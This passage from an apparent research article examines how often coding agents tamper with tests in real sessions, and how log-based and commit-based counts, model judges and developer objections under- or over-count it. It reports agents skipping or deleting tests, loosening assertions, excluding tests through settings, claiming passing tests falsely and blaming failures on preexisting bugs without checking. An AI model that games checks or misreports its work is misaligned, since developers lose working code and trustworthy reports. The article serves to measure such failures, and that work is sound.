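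The rubric also bases each session's rating on its worst point. An agent that skips a test and later restores it still counts as tampering, although the final commit may be good. This makes sense for studying how agents behave, but it means a rate from logs can be higher than a rate from commits even if both methods are accurate.

### Limits of the 1.9% figure

One user supplied 41 of the severe cases. Transluce calls this almost half, but its figures for the total conflict. Its chart of cases by user adds up to 76, while 1.9% of 4,990 sessions is about 95. Without those 41 cases, the rate would fall to 0.7% or 1.1%, depending on which total is right. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions stood out because they contained explicit rules for code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. A different sample of developers could easily produce a very different rate.

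Many other sessions had no check that the agent could weaken. If half of the SWE-chat sessions were like this, the severe rate among the rest would be 3.8%. Dividing by all sessions, like dividing test tampering by all pull requests, includes cases where the agent had no opportunity to tamper, which makes the gap between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions hard to interpret. Sessions also differ in whether they touch tests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) found that 57.9% of the reference patches it drew from real sessions changed no test file.

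Agents often justified leaving out tests by claiming that the failures were unrelated to their work or had existed before they started. They seldom checked, so Transluce could not resolve most of these cases. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, found the same habit. Agents dismissed a final test failure in 321 stages, but they had first run the same test on the starting code to confirm that it already failed in only 23 of them. A researcher with access to the repository can often run that check later, and if the test passes on the starting code, the agent's excuse was wrong.

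The judge had only the transcript, so it couldn't always determine how much a skipped test mattered. It also had trouble with omissions, because showing that an agent never did something requires checking the entire session. Transluce compared the verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled sessions but reports no precision or recall. Model judges can be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a person check 99 of their judge's verdicts on agents' claims. The person found 63 of the claims unsupported, and the judge had accepted 37 of those. They drew no conclusions from that measure. Their judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Opus 5, so Transluce's results are probably more accurate, but it is unknown by how much.

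The figure mostly reflects one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 3,928 of the 4,990 sessions. Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Transluce warns against using its results to compare models, because people chose different models for different tasks.

### Counting only what developers notice

In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports agent conversations to files. They counted misalignment only when the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, so their count would miss most successful tampering.

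GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass with the same model kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. In 38.33% of the episodes the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 22.58% it misreported its own work, sometimes by claiming tests had passed when they hadn't. An episode could belong to more than one category, and no category was specific to test tampering.

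Suppose an agent skips a failing test and reports that everything passes. Tang and colleagues would count the episode if the developer read the diff and asked why the test no longer runs, but not if the developer thanked the agent and moved on. When an agent writes faulty code, the user often sees an error and complains, but tampering removes the error message that would have prompted the complaint.

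The rule can make a worsening problem look like an improvement. If agents tamper in 100 sessions and developers object in 20 of them, the count is 20. If agents tamper in 200 sessions a year later, but developers read less of the code and object in only 10, the count has halved even though tampering has doubled. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment per user message fell over time, but this is weak evidence that unnoticed test edits also fell.

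They are open about the restriction, which has an advantage: a developer's objection is good evidence that the agent did something unwanted, which a judge reading the log might only guess. Two readers checked coverage and gave the extraction an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness, but this check applies only to episodes that produced an objection.

Evidence from ordinary chatbots suggests that silent failures can be very common. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the 62,557 conversations with some kind of failure, the user did not visibly react. In 12% the user clearly did, and the rest were mixed. Among those with more than one user message, the share with no visible reaction was still 50%. Developers using coding agents can also object only to the failures they notice,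 but they are probably more vocal, since those in SWE-chat who used Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of their prompts.

This matters when other researchers reuse the labels. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* removed sessions that Tang and colleagues had labeled as misaligned, so that its sample would contain no known misbehavior. Sessions with unnoticed tampering would have stayed in the sample.

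### Using logs to test a repository detector

Session logs cover too few projects to replace repository mining, but they can show how much tampering a repository detector misses. To measure this, researchers find tampering by reading the logs, then check whether the detector flags the matching commits.

The first step is to choose sessions at random, with a limit for each repository so that Entire's own project doesn't dominate. People then read the logs without seeing the detector's results and record each case of tampering. Replaying the edits shows which cases survived into a commit. Suppose the sample contains 2,000 sessions, and the readers find one case in each of 40:

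| Kind of tampering | Cases in the logs | Cases that reached a commit | Cases the detector flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or skipped test | 16 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Loosened or changed assertion | 18 | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Settings that exclude tests | 6 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 21 | 70% |

The sensitivity is 21 out of 30, which excludes ten more cases that no detector could find in a commit. Those ten still matter for understanding agents, because the logs show tampering in 2.0% of sessions, while even a perfect search of the commits would find it in only 1.5%.

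The overall 70% would change for projects with a different mix of tampering, so the separate figures are more useful. They also show where the detector needs work. In this example, better handling of assertions would help most because the detector misses the most cases there.

With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for the overall sensitivity runs from about 52% to 83%, even if every session is independent. If a larger search of repositories confirmed tampering in 0.7% of changes, dividing by the 70% sensitivity would give a corrected rate of 1.0%, with a range of 0.8% to 1.3%. Narrowing that range would require many more logs, or a model judge that picks out likely cases for people to read.

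Using a model judge to find the cases will inflate the detector's measured sensitivity if both miss the same subtle edits. For example, if the logs contained ten more cases that had reached commits and both had missed them, the true sensitivity would be 21 out of 40 (53%) rather than 21 out of 30 (70%). People should therefore also read a random sample of the sessions that neither flagged.

Researchers can also use the logs to correct for edits that look unauthorised but weren't. Suppose readers who see only the commits confirm 28 cases of tampering, but the logs show that the user had asked for seven of those edits, or a quarter. If the same share is authorised elsewhere, a rate based on commits alone should be reduced by a quarter.

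Matching logs to commits takes some care. According to Entire, one session can produce several checkpoints, and one checkpoint can draw on several sessions. Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously match committed lines to a single session in only 47.7% of cases. Those sessions may be shorter and easier than the rest, so keeping only them could make the detector look better than it is. A safer approach is to treat each group of connected sessions and commits as one unit.

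Rerunning the agents' work would shrink the sample much further. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) started with 8,866 SWE-chat sessions and kept only 206, from 13 developers, after removing sessions it couldn't fully replay and developers with fewer than three usable tasks. A calibration study should be able to keep many more, because measuring a detector's sensitivity doesn't require repeating the agent's whole task. Its sample would still be limited to developers who publish their sessions, so a detector that works well on their projects would need another check before anyone relied on it inside a company.
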